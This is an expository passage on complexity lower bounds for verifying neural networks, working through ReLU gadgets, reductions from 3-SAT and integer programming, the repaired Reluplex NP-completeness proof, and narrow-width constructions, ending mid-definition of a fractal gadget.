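# Complexity lower bounds for neural networks built from small network gadgets, and what they say about trained models

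## Networks, reductions and three kinds of bound

A complexity lower bound for neural networks is a proof that answering some question about networks takes a lot of time or memory, whichever algorithm one uses. The typical question is whether any input makes a given network produce a certain output. Engineers face this question when they verify, for example, that a controller never issues a forbidden command, because they have to rule out every input that would trigger one. Most of the proofs follow the same plan. A theorist takes a problem believed to be hard and builds, by hand, a network that checks proposed solutions to it. The network is made of gadgets, which are small subnetworks with fixed weights that connect much like logic gates in a circuit. These networks are not trained, and how much we can learn from them about trained networks is a separate question.

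### Three machines that accept or reject

A feedforward network consists of layers of units, with no loops. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. The activation function here is nearly always ReLU, relu(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A whole layer computes relu(Ax + c) for a matrix of weights A and a vector of biases c, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a small example that computes the larger of two numbers:

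max(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂) − relu(−x₂)

For the inputs 3 and 2, the three units give 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. The last two units only carry x₂ through unchanged, whatever its sign, which is a common technique in hand-built networks. Bollig allows layers without the ReLU. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, apply the ReLU to every unit, so their networks never output a negative number.

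A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, reads a word, which is a finite sequence of symbols (tokens) from a fixed alphabet. In the version described in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), the transformer first turns each token into a vector that also encodes the token's position. In each layer, attention then adds to the vector at each position a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match, and a small feedforward network processes the result. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector at the final position into a number between 0 and 1 and accepts the word if that number is at least one half. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) instead counts a word as accepted when the output equals 1, and notes that using a threshold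 would not change its results.

A state space model reads the word from left to right. Each layer keeps a vector called the state. At every token, the layer updates the state by a rule that is linear in the old state, then passes the new state through a feedforward network. The model accepts if its output at the last token is 1. Both sequence models therefore use feedforward networks for the local testing, so a gadget designed for a feedforward network can serve in all three architectures.

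### Decision problems, reductions and classes

Complexity theory studies decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about a family of objects called instances. Two decision problems recur in this subject. Reachability asks whether some permitted input to a feedforward network gives an output that meets a given condition. Model satisfiability, which some authors call non-emptiness, asks whether a given sequence model accepts at least one word.

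A reduction from problem X to problem Y is an efficient translation of every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, "efficient" means that the translation takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the instance. Anyone with a fast method for Y can then solve X fast by translating the instance and solving the result, so Y is at least as hard as X. To prove that a question about networks is hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard into the network question, not the other way round.

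A problem Y is hard for a class of problems if every problem in the class reduces to Y, and complete for the class if Y also belongs to it. Cook in 1971 and Levin in 1973 independently proved that SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a logical formula true, is complete for the class NP. Reductions can be chained, so a single reduction from SAT, or from any problem to which SAT reduces, is enough to prove a new problem NP-hard.

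The classes that matter here, from the easiest upwards:

- P: problems that an ordinary algorithm answers in polynomial time.
- NP: problems where every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: problems that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- NEXPTIME: like NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time.
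- EXPSPACE: problems that an algorithm can answer with an exponential amount of memory.
- Undecidable: problems that no algorithm answers correctly on every instance, even with unlimited time and memory.

Each of the first five contains the ones before it, but fewer of these containments have been proved strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether P differs from NP is often ranked as the most important open question in theoretical computer science. The encyclopedia also gives no proof that P differs from PSPACE. Strict containment has been proved for classes that are further apart. NP is strictly smaller than NEXPTIME, and P is strictly smaller than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which lies inside NEXPTIME.

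An NP-hard question has no polynomial-time algorithm if P and NP differ, as nearly everyone believes, while a NEXPTIME-hard question has none even if P equals NP. Both kinds of result concern the worst instances of each size, so many individual networks may still be easy to analyse.

A problem's complexity also depends on how its instances are written. Consider whether a transformer accepts some word of length at most n. If the instance gives n as n tally marks, an algorithm can guess a word and check it in time polynomial in the instance's size. If it gives n in binary, n takes only about log₂ n digits, so the words can be exponentially longer than the instance. Sälzer and colleagues proved the first version NP-complete and the second NEXPTIME-complete for sufficiently powerful transformers.

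### Hardness bounds, capacity floors and capacity ceilings

State space models have results of three quite different sorts, which makes them a good place to learn to tell the sorts apart.

A hardness bound limits the algorithms that answer a question about a network given as input. For example, Alsmann and Lange proved that model satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for state space models that compute with a fixed number of bits, at least six, if the state update may depend on the current token.

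A capacity floor is a proof by construction that an architecture can compute at least a given set of functions. Sarrof and colleagues, whose work Alsmann and Lange cite, showed that state space models can recognise every star-free language. These languages are the regular patterns you can describe without counting in cycles. For example, "every a has a b somewhere after it" is star-free, but "the number of a's is even" is not.

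A capacity ceiling is a proof that an architecture cannot solve problems outside a given class, whatever its weights. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (also cited by Alsmann and Lange) proved that state space models with quantised (low-precision) numbers recognise only languages in TC0. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that compare a count to a threshold.

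Researchers use "lower bound" for both hardness bounds and capacity floors. Alsmann and Lange use it for hardness, while the survey of earlier work in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) uses it for floors. That survey lists logics that are floors or ceilings on what transformers can express. It includes a result by Chiang and colleagues, who proved that a certain first-order logic with counting is a ceiling for transformers with fixed precision and a floor for transformers that compute with exact real numbers. A bound therefore means little without its assumptions about arithmetic.

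A low ceiling and a severe hardness bound can hold for the same model. A quantised state space model has a TC0 ceiling, and TC0 lies inside P, so running the model on one word takes polynomial time. Deciding whether it accepts any word at all is PSPACE-complete. Searching for such a word is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, and the best upper bound that Alsmann and Lange give on the length of the shortest accepted word is exponential in the size of the model and the number of bits.

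A reduction turns a floor into a hardness bound. Suppose the solutions of a hard problem X can be written as words, and an efficient procedure turns each instance I of X into a network N that accepts exactly the words that encode solutions of I. Then N accepts some word if and only if I has a solution. The procedure is therefore a reduction from X to model satisfiability, so model satisfiability is at least as hard as X.

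The network in this argument only has to check a proposed solution to X. Whoever chooses the input word proposes the solution, and finding one that works is the hard part. A hardness bound of this kind is therefore no evidence that the architecture can solve X, though headlines saying that transformers "encode" a hard problem can obscure this.

A capacity floor alone is not enough for the argument, because the network must also be small. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer parts, shows how to compute any true-or-false function of m bits with one feedforward network that has a single hidden layer. The construction uses one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵐ possible inputs. It gives an excellent capacity floor because it covers every such function, but it is useless as a step in a reduction from SAT. A formula with 50 variables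 would need more than 10¹⁵ hidden units, and writing the network down would take longer than solving the formula by many sensible methods.

Sälzer and colleagues defend model satisfiability as the bare core of most verification tasks. Suppose a company wants to be sure that its model accepts only messages in which every key from some list has a permitted value right after it. This property fails if the model accepts some message in which a listed key lacks a permitted value right after it. Checking whether such a message exists is model satisfiability with an extra condition on the message. Hardness proved for the bare problem carries over to these richer ones, but only for methods that are fully automatic and always give the right answer, so it doesn't apply to a tool that sometimes replies "don't know".

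### Three gadgets

Alsmann and Lange build their checkers from three tests, each a ReLU network that should output 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- Equality with b: relu(relu(x − (b − 1)) − 2·relu(x − b))
- At most b: relu(relu(b + 1 − x) − relu(b − x))
- Conjunction of k inputs: the equality test with b = k, applied to the sum x₁ + … + xₖ

In the equality test, the first inner unit starts to rise at b − 1 and reaches 1 at b. The second inner unit switches on at b with twice the slope and the opposite sign, so the total falls back to 0 at b + 1. Past that point the total is negative, and the outer ReLU sets it to 0. The at-most test subtracts one ramp from another. The difference is 1 up to b, falls to 0 between b and b + 1, and stays there. Conjunction works because k bits add up to k only when all of them are 1.

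With b = 3, and so with three inputs for the conjunction, the values are:

| x (for conjunction, the sum of the inputs) | Equality with 3 | At most 3 | Conjunction of three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | relu(0 − 0) = 0 | relu(2 − 1) = 1 | 0 |
| 3 | relu(1 − 0) = 1 | relu(1 − 0) = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | relu(2 − 2) = 0 | relu(0 − 0) = 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | relu(0.5 − 0) = 0.5 | relu(1.5 − 0.5) = 1 | 0.5 |

Every entry is correct for whole numbers. At 2.5, the equality test gives 0.5, which is neither yes nor no. The at-most test is correct at 2.5, but at 3.5 it also gives relu(0.5 − 0) = 0.5.

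No choice of weights can fix this. Weighted sums and ReLU are continuous, so every ReLU network computes a continuous function, and a continuous function that is 0 at 2 and 1 at 3 must take every value between 0 and 1 somewhere between those two points. Yang and colleagues make the same observation about comparisons in general and give versions with an adjustable tolerance ε. Their equality test is correct at the target and at any distance of ε or more from it, and gives a fraction in the gap. With ε = 1 and the target at b, it is the same function as Alsmann and Lange's. A smaller ε narrows the gap without closing it, and the weights grow as 1/ε.

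How much the gap matters depends on who controls the input. A sequence model reads tokens from a finite alphabet, and the builder chooses which numbers represent them and can therefore keep every tested quantity an integer. A feedforward network takes a vector of real numbers, which may include fractions such as 2.5. Reductions to reachability therefore need a way to rule out fractions, and the reduction from 3-SAT (satisfiability of formulas built from three-part clauses) includes a gadget that does this.

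Conjunction works on an even narrower range of inputs, because it can fail even when they are whole numbers. The two-input gadget adds its inputs and applies the equality test with b = 2, so it outputs 1 on the inputs 2 and 0, wrongly indicating that both are 1. Alsmann and Lange state their lemma for all natural numbers, but the formula doesn't work for all of them. This error doesn't affect the proof described below, where the conjunction receives only the outputs of other tests, which are always 0 or 1. The formula used by Yang and colleagues can also fail on other whole numbers. They compute conjunction as a minimum, which correctly gives 0 on the inputs 2 and 0 but gives 2 on the inputs 2 and 2, though they claim it only for inputs of 0 and 1.

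### Joining gadgets, and what a reduction has to prove

Two operations join gadgets into larger networks. Serial composition feeds the output of N₂ into N₁, so the depths add up: (N₁ ∘ N₂)(x) = N₁(N₂(x)). Side-by-side concatenation runs two networks on separate inputs and lists both results: (N₁ ∥ N₂)(x₁, x₂) = (N₁(x₁), N₂(x₂)). The widths add up, and every weight between the two networks is zero, so neither affects the other. If one network has fewer layers, the builder pads it with units that pass their input along unchanged. A single ReLU unit does this for any nonnegative number, which covers the outputs of all three tests.

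Because the sizes of joined gadgets only add, a network built from many gadgets can still be of reasonable size. Alsmann and Lange's simplest hardness proof uses all of this. It starts from zero-one integer programming, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether, given d columns of d whole numbers each and a target column t, some selection of the columns, each used at most once, adds up to t.

Their state space model has the column numbers 1 to d as its alphabet, so the word "1 3" proposes the first and third columns. As it reads, the state accumulates the sum of the chosen columns and also a tally of how often each column has come up. At the end of the word a feedforward network inspects the state:

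N∧ ∘ (N₌ₜ₁ ∥ … ∥ N₌ₜd ∥ N≤₁ ∥ … ∥ N≤₁)

The d equality tests compare the sum with the target entry by entry, and the d at-most tests check that no column appears twice. The conjunction gadget then checks whether all 2d tests passed. Each gadget has three units, so the inspector has 6d + 3 units in four layers.

A reduction of this kind is correct only if its builder can prove three things about it:

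- Completeness: if the original instance has a solution, the network accepts some input.
- Soundness: if the network accepts some input, the original instance has a solution.
- Polynomial size: an algorithm can write the network down in time polynomial in the size of the original instance.

("Completeness" here has nothing to do with being complete for a class. The two usages grew up separately.)

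Completeness is easy to prove in this example. If a selection of columns works, every test outputs 1 on the word that lists its column numbers, in any order. An all-zero target needs separate treatment because the matching word is empty, but the answer is always yes, since choosing no columns solves it. The network's size is also easy to bound. The numbers in the columns and the target become weights and biases, written in binary as in the instance, and the number of units grows in proportion to d.

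Soundness takes more care because it concerns every input, including those nobody had in mind. If the two columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the target is (2, 0), no selection works, since the first column may count only once. But the word "1 1" produces the sum (2, 0) and passes both equality tests. The model rejects it only because the first tally is 2, which fails the at-most test. Without the at-most tests, the network would accept a word for an instance with no solution, and the hardness proof would fail. The pair 2 and 0 in the conjunction gadget and the input 2.5 in the equality gadget cause the same unsoundness wherever an input can produce them.

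Model satisfiability for state space models is NP-hard when the instance also includes a limit on word length, written in unary. A limit of d is enough here because no valid word repeats a column. The problem is also in NP, since an algorithm can guess a word and run the model on it, so it is NP-complete.

Longer proofs meet the same obligations one gadget at a time. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), one reduction starts from a tiling problem, which is to decide whether a grid can be filled with given tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Separate gadgets check the tiles along the border and the match between neighbours. The proof shows that each gadget is sound, concludes that the assembled recogniser accepts exactly the words that encode a correct tiling, and then counts symbols to confirm that the recogniser has polynomial size. Working in pieces keeps such proofs manageable,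 provided each gadget receives only the kind of input for which it was proved correct.

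## A logic formula inside a feedforward network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm for verifying ReLU networks and proves in an appendix that the problem the algorithm solves is NP-complete. In the paper's version of reachability, the conditions on the inputs and on the outputs are lists of linear equations and inequalities.

Such a proof has two parts. A reduction from 3-SAT shows that reachability is NP-hard, and a separate argument shows that it is in NP. The result is correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired a flaw in each part. Both flaws arise because the inputs of a feedforward network are real numbers rather than bits.

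### From clauses to units

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause. In the network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three gadgets do the logic:

- Negation: 1 − x
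- Disjunction: or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- Conjunction of m clauses: y = y₁ + … + yₘ, together with the output condition y = m

If no literal in a clause is true, the disjunction gadget outputs 1 − relu(1) = 0. If one, two or three literals are true, the ReLU's input is 0, −1 or −2, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs exactly 1. The output must be capped at 1 because the conjunction gadget adds up the clauses' outputs. Without the cap, a clause with three true literals could contribute 3 and make up for two false clauses.

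Sälzer and Lange illustrate the construction with a formula of three clauses over four variables. The conference paper prints X₁ twice in the first clause, while the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), has three different variables there:

(X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃)

The network for this formula computes

y = or(x₀, x₁, x₂) + or(1 − x₀, x₁, 1 − x₂) + or(1 − x₁, x₂, x₃)

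and the output condition is y = 3.

The input (0, 1, 0, 1) makes X₁ and X₃ true. The literals of the first clause add up to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, those of the second to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and those of the third to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. All three disjunction gadgets output 1, so y = 3 and the network meets the condition. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the sums are 2, 0 and 2, so the second gadget outputs 0 and y = 2. This assignment makes the second clause false because X₀ and X₂ are true and X₁ is false. Of the sixteen possible assignments, ten satisfy the formula and six don't, and the network gives the right answer on all of them.

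### Fractions break the first version

If every input is 1/2, then every literal, negated or not, is also 1/2, and the literals of each clause add up to 3/2. Each disjunction gadget outputs 1 − relu(−1/2) = 1, so y equals the number of clauses.

This happens for every 3-SAT formula, including unsatisfiable ones. For example, negating three variables in every possible way gives eight clauses. Any assignment makes exactly one of them false, so y = 7 for every input of zeros and ones, but the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) gives y = 8. Unless the reduction excludes fractions, it turns every formula into a yes instance and is therefore unsound.

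The conditions on the input can't exclude values between 0 and 1. They are linear inequalities, and if two points satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so does every point on the line segment between them. Any list that permits both 0 and 1 also permits 1/2, so the network itself has to help exclude the values in between.

Katz and colleagues restricted each input to the range from 0 to 1 and attached a further gadget to it, with a very small number ε:

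relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε)

They required the gadget's output to lie between 0 and ε, and stated incorrectly that this happens only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. The output is ε at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = ε, stays at 0 until x = 1 − ε, and rises back to ε at x = 1. It therefore lies between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1, so the requirement excludes none of these values. Sälzer and Lange give the counterexample x = 2ε, where the output is 0 although x is more than ε from both 0 and 1.

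The rest of the reduction would have worked with a gadget that forced every input to be close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues allowed for inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1 by letting y lie anywhere between m(1 − ε) and m. If all the literals of some clause are at most ε, that clause contributes at most 3ε and the others at most 1 each, so y is at most m − 1 + 3ε. This is less than m(1 − ε) whenever ε is below 1/(m + 3), so the input is correctly rejected. With the faulty gadget, however, the input of halves is still accepted, since it gives y = m.

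The repair by Sälzer and Lange is

bool(x) = relu(1/2 − x) + relu(x − 1/2) − 1/2

with the requirement that the output be 0. The proof that this works takes two lines:

- For every number t, relu(t) + relu(−t) = |t|, so bool(x) = |x − 1/2| − 1/2.
- This is 0 exactly when |x − 1/2| = 1/2, which means x = 0 or x = 1.

This gadget uses the original's two ReLU units with ε set to 1/2. The main change is the condition on their output. The original gadget's output is largest when x is 0 or 1, but Katz and colleagues required it to be small. The repaired version requires the two units to sum to exactly 1/2.

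The table compares the two versions on the example formula, with ε = 0.1 for the original. The original conditions are that each gadget's output lies between 0 and 0.1 and that y lies between 2.7 and 3.

| Input | Clause outputs | y | Original gadget, each input | Repaired gadget, each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | −1/2 |

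Both versions accept the first input and reject the second. Only the repaired one rejects the third.

The repaired gadget outputs 0 only at the points 0 and 1. Because the output condition is an exact equation, it can distinguish these two points from all others. The gadget therefore doesn't have to output 1 at these points and 0 everywhere else, which no continuous function can do.

With this gadget the reduction is correct. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the matching input makes every bool gadget output 0 and gives y = m. Conversely, if an input meets the output conditions, its entries are all 0 or 1. No clause can contribute more than 1, so a total of m means that every clause contributes 1 and therefore contains a true literal. The network needs one ReLU unit for each clause and two for each variable, which makes 11 in the example. It also contains units that pass on their weighted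 sum without a ReLU. A pair of ReLU units can replace each of these, since s = relu(s) − relu(−s), so the problem stays NP-hard when every hidden unit uses the ReLU.

Sälzer and Lange note that an extended version of *Reluplex*, which appeared in 2021 while their own paper was in press, repairs the gadget in a slightly different way. The extended version still contains the flaw in the other half of the proof.

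### The certificate for a yes answer

To show that reachability is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed using the input itself as the certificate. Their procedure guesses the input values, runs the network on them, and tests the conditions on the result. Each step takes time polynomial in the combined size of the network and the guessed input.

The guessed input may be too long to serve as a certificate, whose length must be polynomial in the size of the instance. Most real numbers have no finite description, and even a fraction can have a numerator and denominator with exponentially many digits. Katz and colleagues gave no reason why a network that can meet the conditions must be able to meet them on an input with a short enough description.

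Sälzer and Lange guess something else. For each ReLU unit, they guess a single bit, which says whether the unit is active (its weighted sum s is at least 0) or inactive (s is at most 0). The bit turns the equation v = relu(s) into ordinary linear conditions:

- Active: s ≥ 0 and v = s
- Inactive: s ≤ 0 and v = 0

Once every unit has its bit, the question becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. A solution contains an input that meets the conditions. Conversely, any input that meets the conditions puts each unit in one of its two states, and the linear program for that pattern of bits has a solution. The certificate is therefore one bit per ReLU unit, however complicated the input is.

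In the 3-SAT network, the bits for each bool gadget determine the value of its variable. Suppose the unit relu(1/2 − x) is active and the unit relu(x − 1/2) is inactive. Then x is at most 1/2 and the gadget's output is −x, so requiring the output to be 0 gives x = 0. Swapping the two states gives x = 1. If both units are active or both are inactive, x has to be 1/2, the output is −1/2, and the linear program has no solution. Guessing the states of these units therefore amounts to guessing a truth assignment, so the search in the logical problem reappears even though the network's inputs are continuous.

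In their journal version, Sälzer and Lange extend the argument to every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, by guessing which piece each unit uses. They also supply the bound that was missing in 2017. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial size. So every yes instance has an input with a short description, and the certificate that Katz and colleagues proposed was valid, though it lacked a justification.

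### Few ReLU units make the problem easy

The same argument yields an algorithm that tries every pattern of bits instead of guessing one. A network with k ReLU units has 2ᵏ patterns, each pattern gives one linear program, and the answer is yes if at least one of these programs has a solution. If k never exceeds some fixed number, 2ᵏ is bounded by a constant, so reachability is solvable in time polynomial in the size of the instance. Sälzer and Lange state this result as a corollary.

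The number of layers, inputs and purely linear units doesn't matter for this result. Bollig notes the extreme case of a network without any ReLU, where a single linear program is enough to answer the question. The bound k can also grow with the network's size, as long as it is at most a constant times the logarithm of that size, because 2ᵏ is then still polynomial in the size.

The method quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. It needs at most 2,048 linear programs for the example network, which has 11 units. A network with 300 units, the number in each of the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

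Many of those patterns may never occur for any input, though. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches between its two states at a flat boundary, which is a straight line if there are two inputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the fact that m such boundaries divide d-dimensional space into a number of regions that grows no faster than mᵈ. With two inputs and 300 units there are at most 45,151 regions, few enough to examine one by one. Enumeration gets much harder as d grows, and this seems to be unavoidable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, for several basic verification problems, enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time depends on the number of inputs.

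### Hardness with one hidden layer, or with three weight values

The reduction from 3-SAT uses several layers and one output for each variable besides y. One might hope that simpler networks are easier to check, but Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They merge the gadgets into a single sum:

y = Σᵢ [relu(1/2 − xᵢ) + relu(xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σⱼ relu(1 − sⱼ)

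Here i runs over the n variables, j runs over the clauses, and sⱼ is the sum of the literals in clause j. The input conditions keep every xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the output condition is y = n/2.

Each bracket equals |xᵢ − 1/2|, which is at most 1/2 on the permitted range and equals 1/2 only at the endpoints, so the first sum is at most n/2. The second sum is a nonnegative penalty that is 0 only if the literals of each clause add up to at least 1. So y can equal n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true literal.

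In the example n = 4, so the target is 2. The input (0, 1, 0, 1) gives 2 − 0 = 2, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 2 − 1 = 1 because it makes the second clause false, and the input (½, ½, ½, ½) gives 0. This version needs the range condition, although the earlier version did not. If x₃ were allowed to be −1, the input (1, 0, 1, −1) would have a first sum of 3 and a penalty of 1, so it would reach the target despite violating the second clause.

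Sälzer and Lange also prove that, for any two positive rational numbers c and d, reachability is NP-hard for networks in which every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on the convenient numbers used in the gadgets so far, such as −1, 1/2 and 1, which might be an unlikely combination in a real network.

The main difficulty in that proof is again to force an input to take one of two values. The gadget for this is

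disc(x) = d − c·relu(−cx) − c·relu(dx)

When c = d = 1, it equals 1 − |x|, which is 0 only at 1 and −1, so these two numbers can stand for true and false. For other values of c and d, the two zeros are at 1/c and −d/c². Longer chains of units multiply repeatedly by the permitted weights to build the constants that the remaining gadgets need.

Neither theorem implies the other. The networks with three weight values have eight layers and, for n variables, 2n + 1 outputs, while the networks with one hidden layer and one output use more than three weight values. Sälzer and Lange don't prove hardness for networks that satisfy both restrictions.

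Another of their variants drops the disjunction gadgets and outputs the sum of each clause's literals directly, requiring each sum to be at least 1. The problem is still NP-hard, even though the only ReLU units left are those in the bool gadgets, each of which reads a single input. Checking the clauses takes only linear inequalities. The ReLUs are needed to force a choice between two values, and many such choices together make the search hard.

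Later results ruled out other possible explanations for the difficulty. A verifier usually asks whether all permitted inputs are safe, which is the opposite of asking whether some input is unsafe, so the corresponding class is coNP, where no answers have short certificates. Froese and colleagues proved that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output on any set of inputs that contains a small region with room in every direction, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a specially shaped set. Making the connections sparse doesn't remove the difficulty either, since the constructions in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* use a single hidden layer in which each unit has only a constant number of nonzero weights, all of moderate size.

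### All networks and one network

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm correctly decides reachability for all ReLU networks. The same holds for networks restricted to one hidden layer and one output, and for networks restricted to the weights −c, 0 and d. It also holds for any class that includes one of these families.

The theorem has no consequences for any single network, because complexity theory measures how effort grows as instances get larger. For one network and one pair of conditions, the answer is either yes or no, and a program that prints the correct answer solves that instance immediately, although someone still has to find out which answer is correct. Even networks built from formulas are often easy to check. In the example above, ten of the sixteen assignments work, so a few random guesses would almost certainly find one.

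Sälzer and Lange go further when they discuss practice. They argue that real networks easily meet the requirements for hardness, and conclude that no practically relevant class of networks is likely to have a polynomial-time method. This is too strong if the class consists of the networks that training produces. Their theorems apply to a class that contains the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, and a trained network isn't necessarily one of those just because it has a hidden layer or weights of both signs. The reduction therefore doesn't establish whether trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues were more cautious, expecting poor performance in the worst case but writing that "the performance in practice can be quite reasonable", as it often is for programs that solve SAT.

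The hardness of the construction with one hidden layer depends partly on precisely tuned weights. The target n/2 is the largest value the output can reach on the permitted range, so slightly reducing one weight can make the target unreachable even if the formula is satisfiable. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, examined whether random noise would remove the hardness in general. In this model, an adversary chooses a network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise.

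The proof starts from a gap version of 3-SAT. By a theorem of Håstad, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian's network has one hidden layer with four ReLU units per clause, plus one inactive unit. Its maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the network needs no separate gadget to exclude fractional inputs.

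For a formula with 600 clauses, the maximum output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second, and the verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 190. By Soltanalian's bounds, noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) shifts the output by at most about 5.4 on average, well within the margin of 10. Both the margin and the shift grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the margin still exceeds the average shift in larger formulas. For m clauses, the probability that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

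Therefore, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which hardly anyone believes. This means the hardness doesn't depend on perfectly tuned weights. But the noisy networks are all close to one built from a formula, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

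## How narrow or coarse a network can be and still be hard to check

The reductions from 3-SAT above give every variable its own input, so a formula with a thousand variables needs a network at least a thousand units wide. They leave open whether checking gets easier when the width, meaning the largest number of units in any hidden layer, stays at a small constant. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that reachability is NP-complete for networks of width 4, even if the only input is one real number between 0 and 1.

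These networks use depth in place of width, and their depth grows in proportion to the number of variables times the number of clauses. They work much like a simple program, where the width is the number of real values it can hold at once and each layer performs one small operation on them.

### Packing an assignment into one number

Bournez and colleagues write a truth assignment as the base-4 digits of one number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes

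x = 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64

Binary digits would be shorter, but no ReLU network can read them, because the first one jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. With the base-4 digits 1 and 3, a code that starts with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a code that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. No code lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so a continuous function has room to climb from 1 to 3 there:

lead(x) = 1 + relu(2 − relu(6 − 8x))

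The function lead(x) is 1 up to x = 1/2 and 3 from x = 3/4 onwards. After computing the first digit, the network can remove it with shift(x) = relu(4x − lead(x)). For x = 29/64, the first digit is 1, and removing it leaves 13/16. The next digit is 3, and removing it leaves 1/4. The last digit is 1, and removing it leaves 0.

Two units per layer are enough to extract a digit. One unit carries x unchanged while the other computes relu(6 − 8x) and then, in the next layer, relu(2 − relu(6 − 8x)). Bournez and colleagues prove more generally that two units per layer can compute any nested chain of minima and maxima of linear functions of x, with at most one layer for each link in the chain, because min(a, b) = a − relu(a − b).

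To evaluate the formula, the network keeps a second number p, whose base-4 digits record which clauses are false. For each clause it does the following:

- It replaces p with 3/4 + p/4. This moves the earlier records one place to the right and puts a 3, for "false so far", in front.
- It reads the digits of x one by one. If a digit makes one of the clause's literals true and p is at least 3/4, it subtracts 3/4 from p, which turns the leading 3 into a 0.
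- It moves each digit to the back of x after reading it, so that x has its old value again when the clause is finished.

The table shows 29/64 passing through the clause (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃), which the assignment makes false, and the clause (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃), which it makes true.

| Step | x | p |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 29/64 | 0 |
| Open the first clause | 29/64 | 3/4 |
| Read X₁ (true) | 53/64 | 3/4 |
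| Read X₂ (false) | 23/64 | 3/4 |
| Read X₃ (true) | 29/64 | 3/4 |
| Open the second clause | 29/64 | 15/16 |
| Read X₁ (true) | 53/64 | 3/16 |
| Read X₂ (false) | 23/64 | 3/16 |
| Read X₃ (true) | 29/64 | 3/16 |

The result, 3/16, has the base-4 digits 0, for the second clause, and 3, for the first. The output is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause, which completes this half of the reduction. The network needs three units per layer, two for the current gadget and one to carry the other number. Reachability is therefore NP-complete at width 3 if only valid codes are allowed as inputs.

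### The fractal gadget

A verifier normally has to consider every real number between 0 and 1, and nearly all of them encode no assignment. The network can't convert such numbers into codes. A continuous function maps an interval to an interval or to a single point, and the codes are isolated points, so a continuous map from [0, 1] into the set of codes has the same value everywhere. The network can, however, measure whether its input is a code. Bournez and colleagues start from an ideal function for this:

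- F(x) = 4x − 1 if x is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2
- F(x) = 4x − 3 if x is at least 3/4
- F(x) = 1 otherwise

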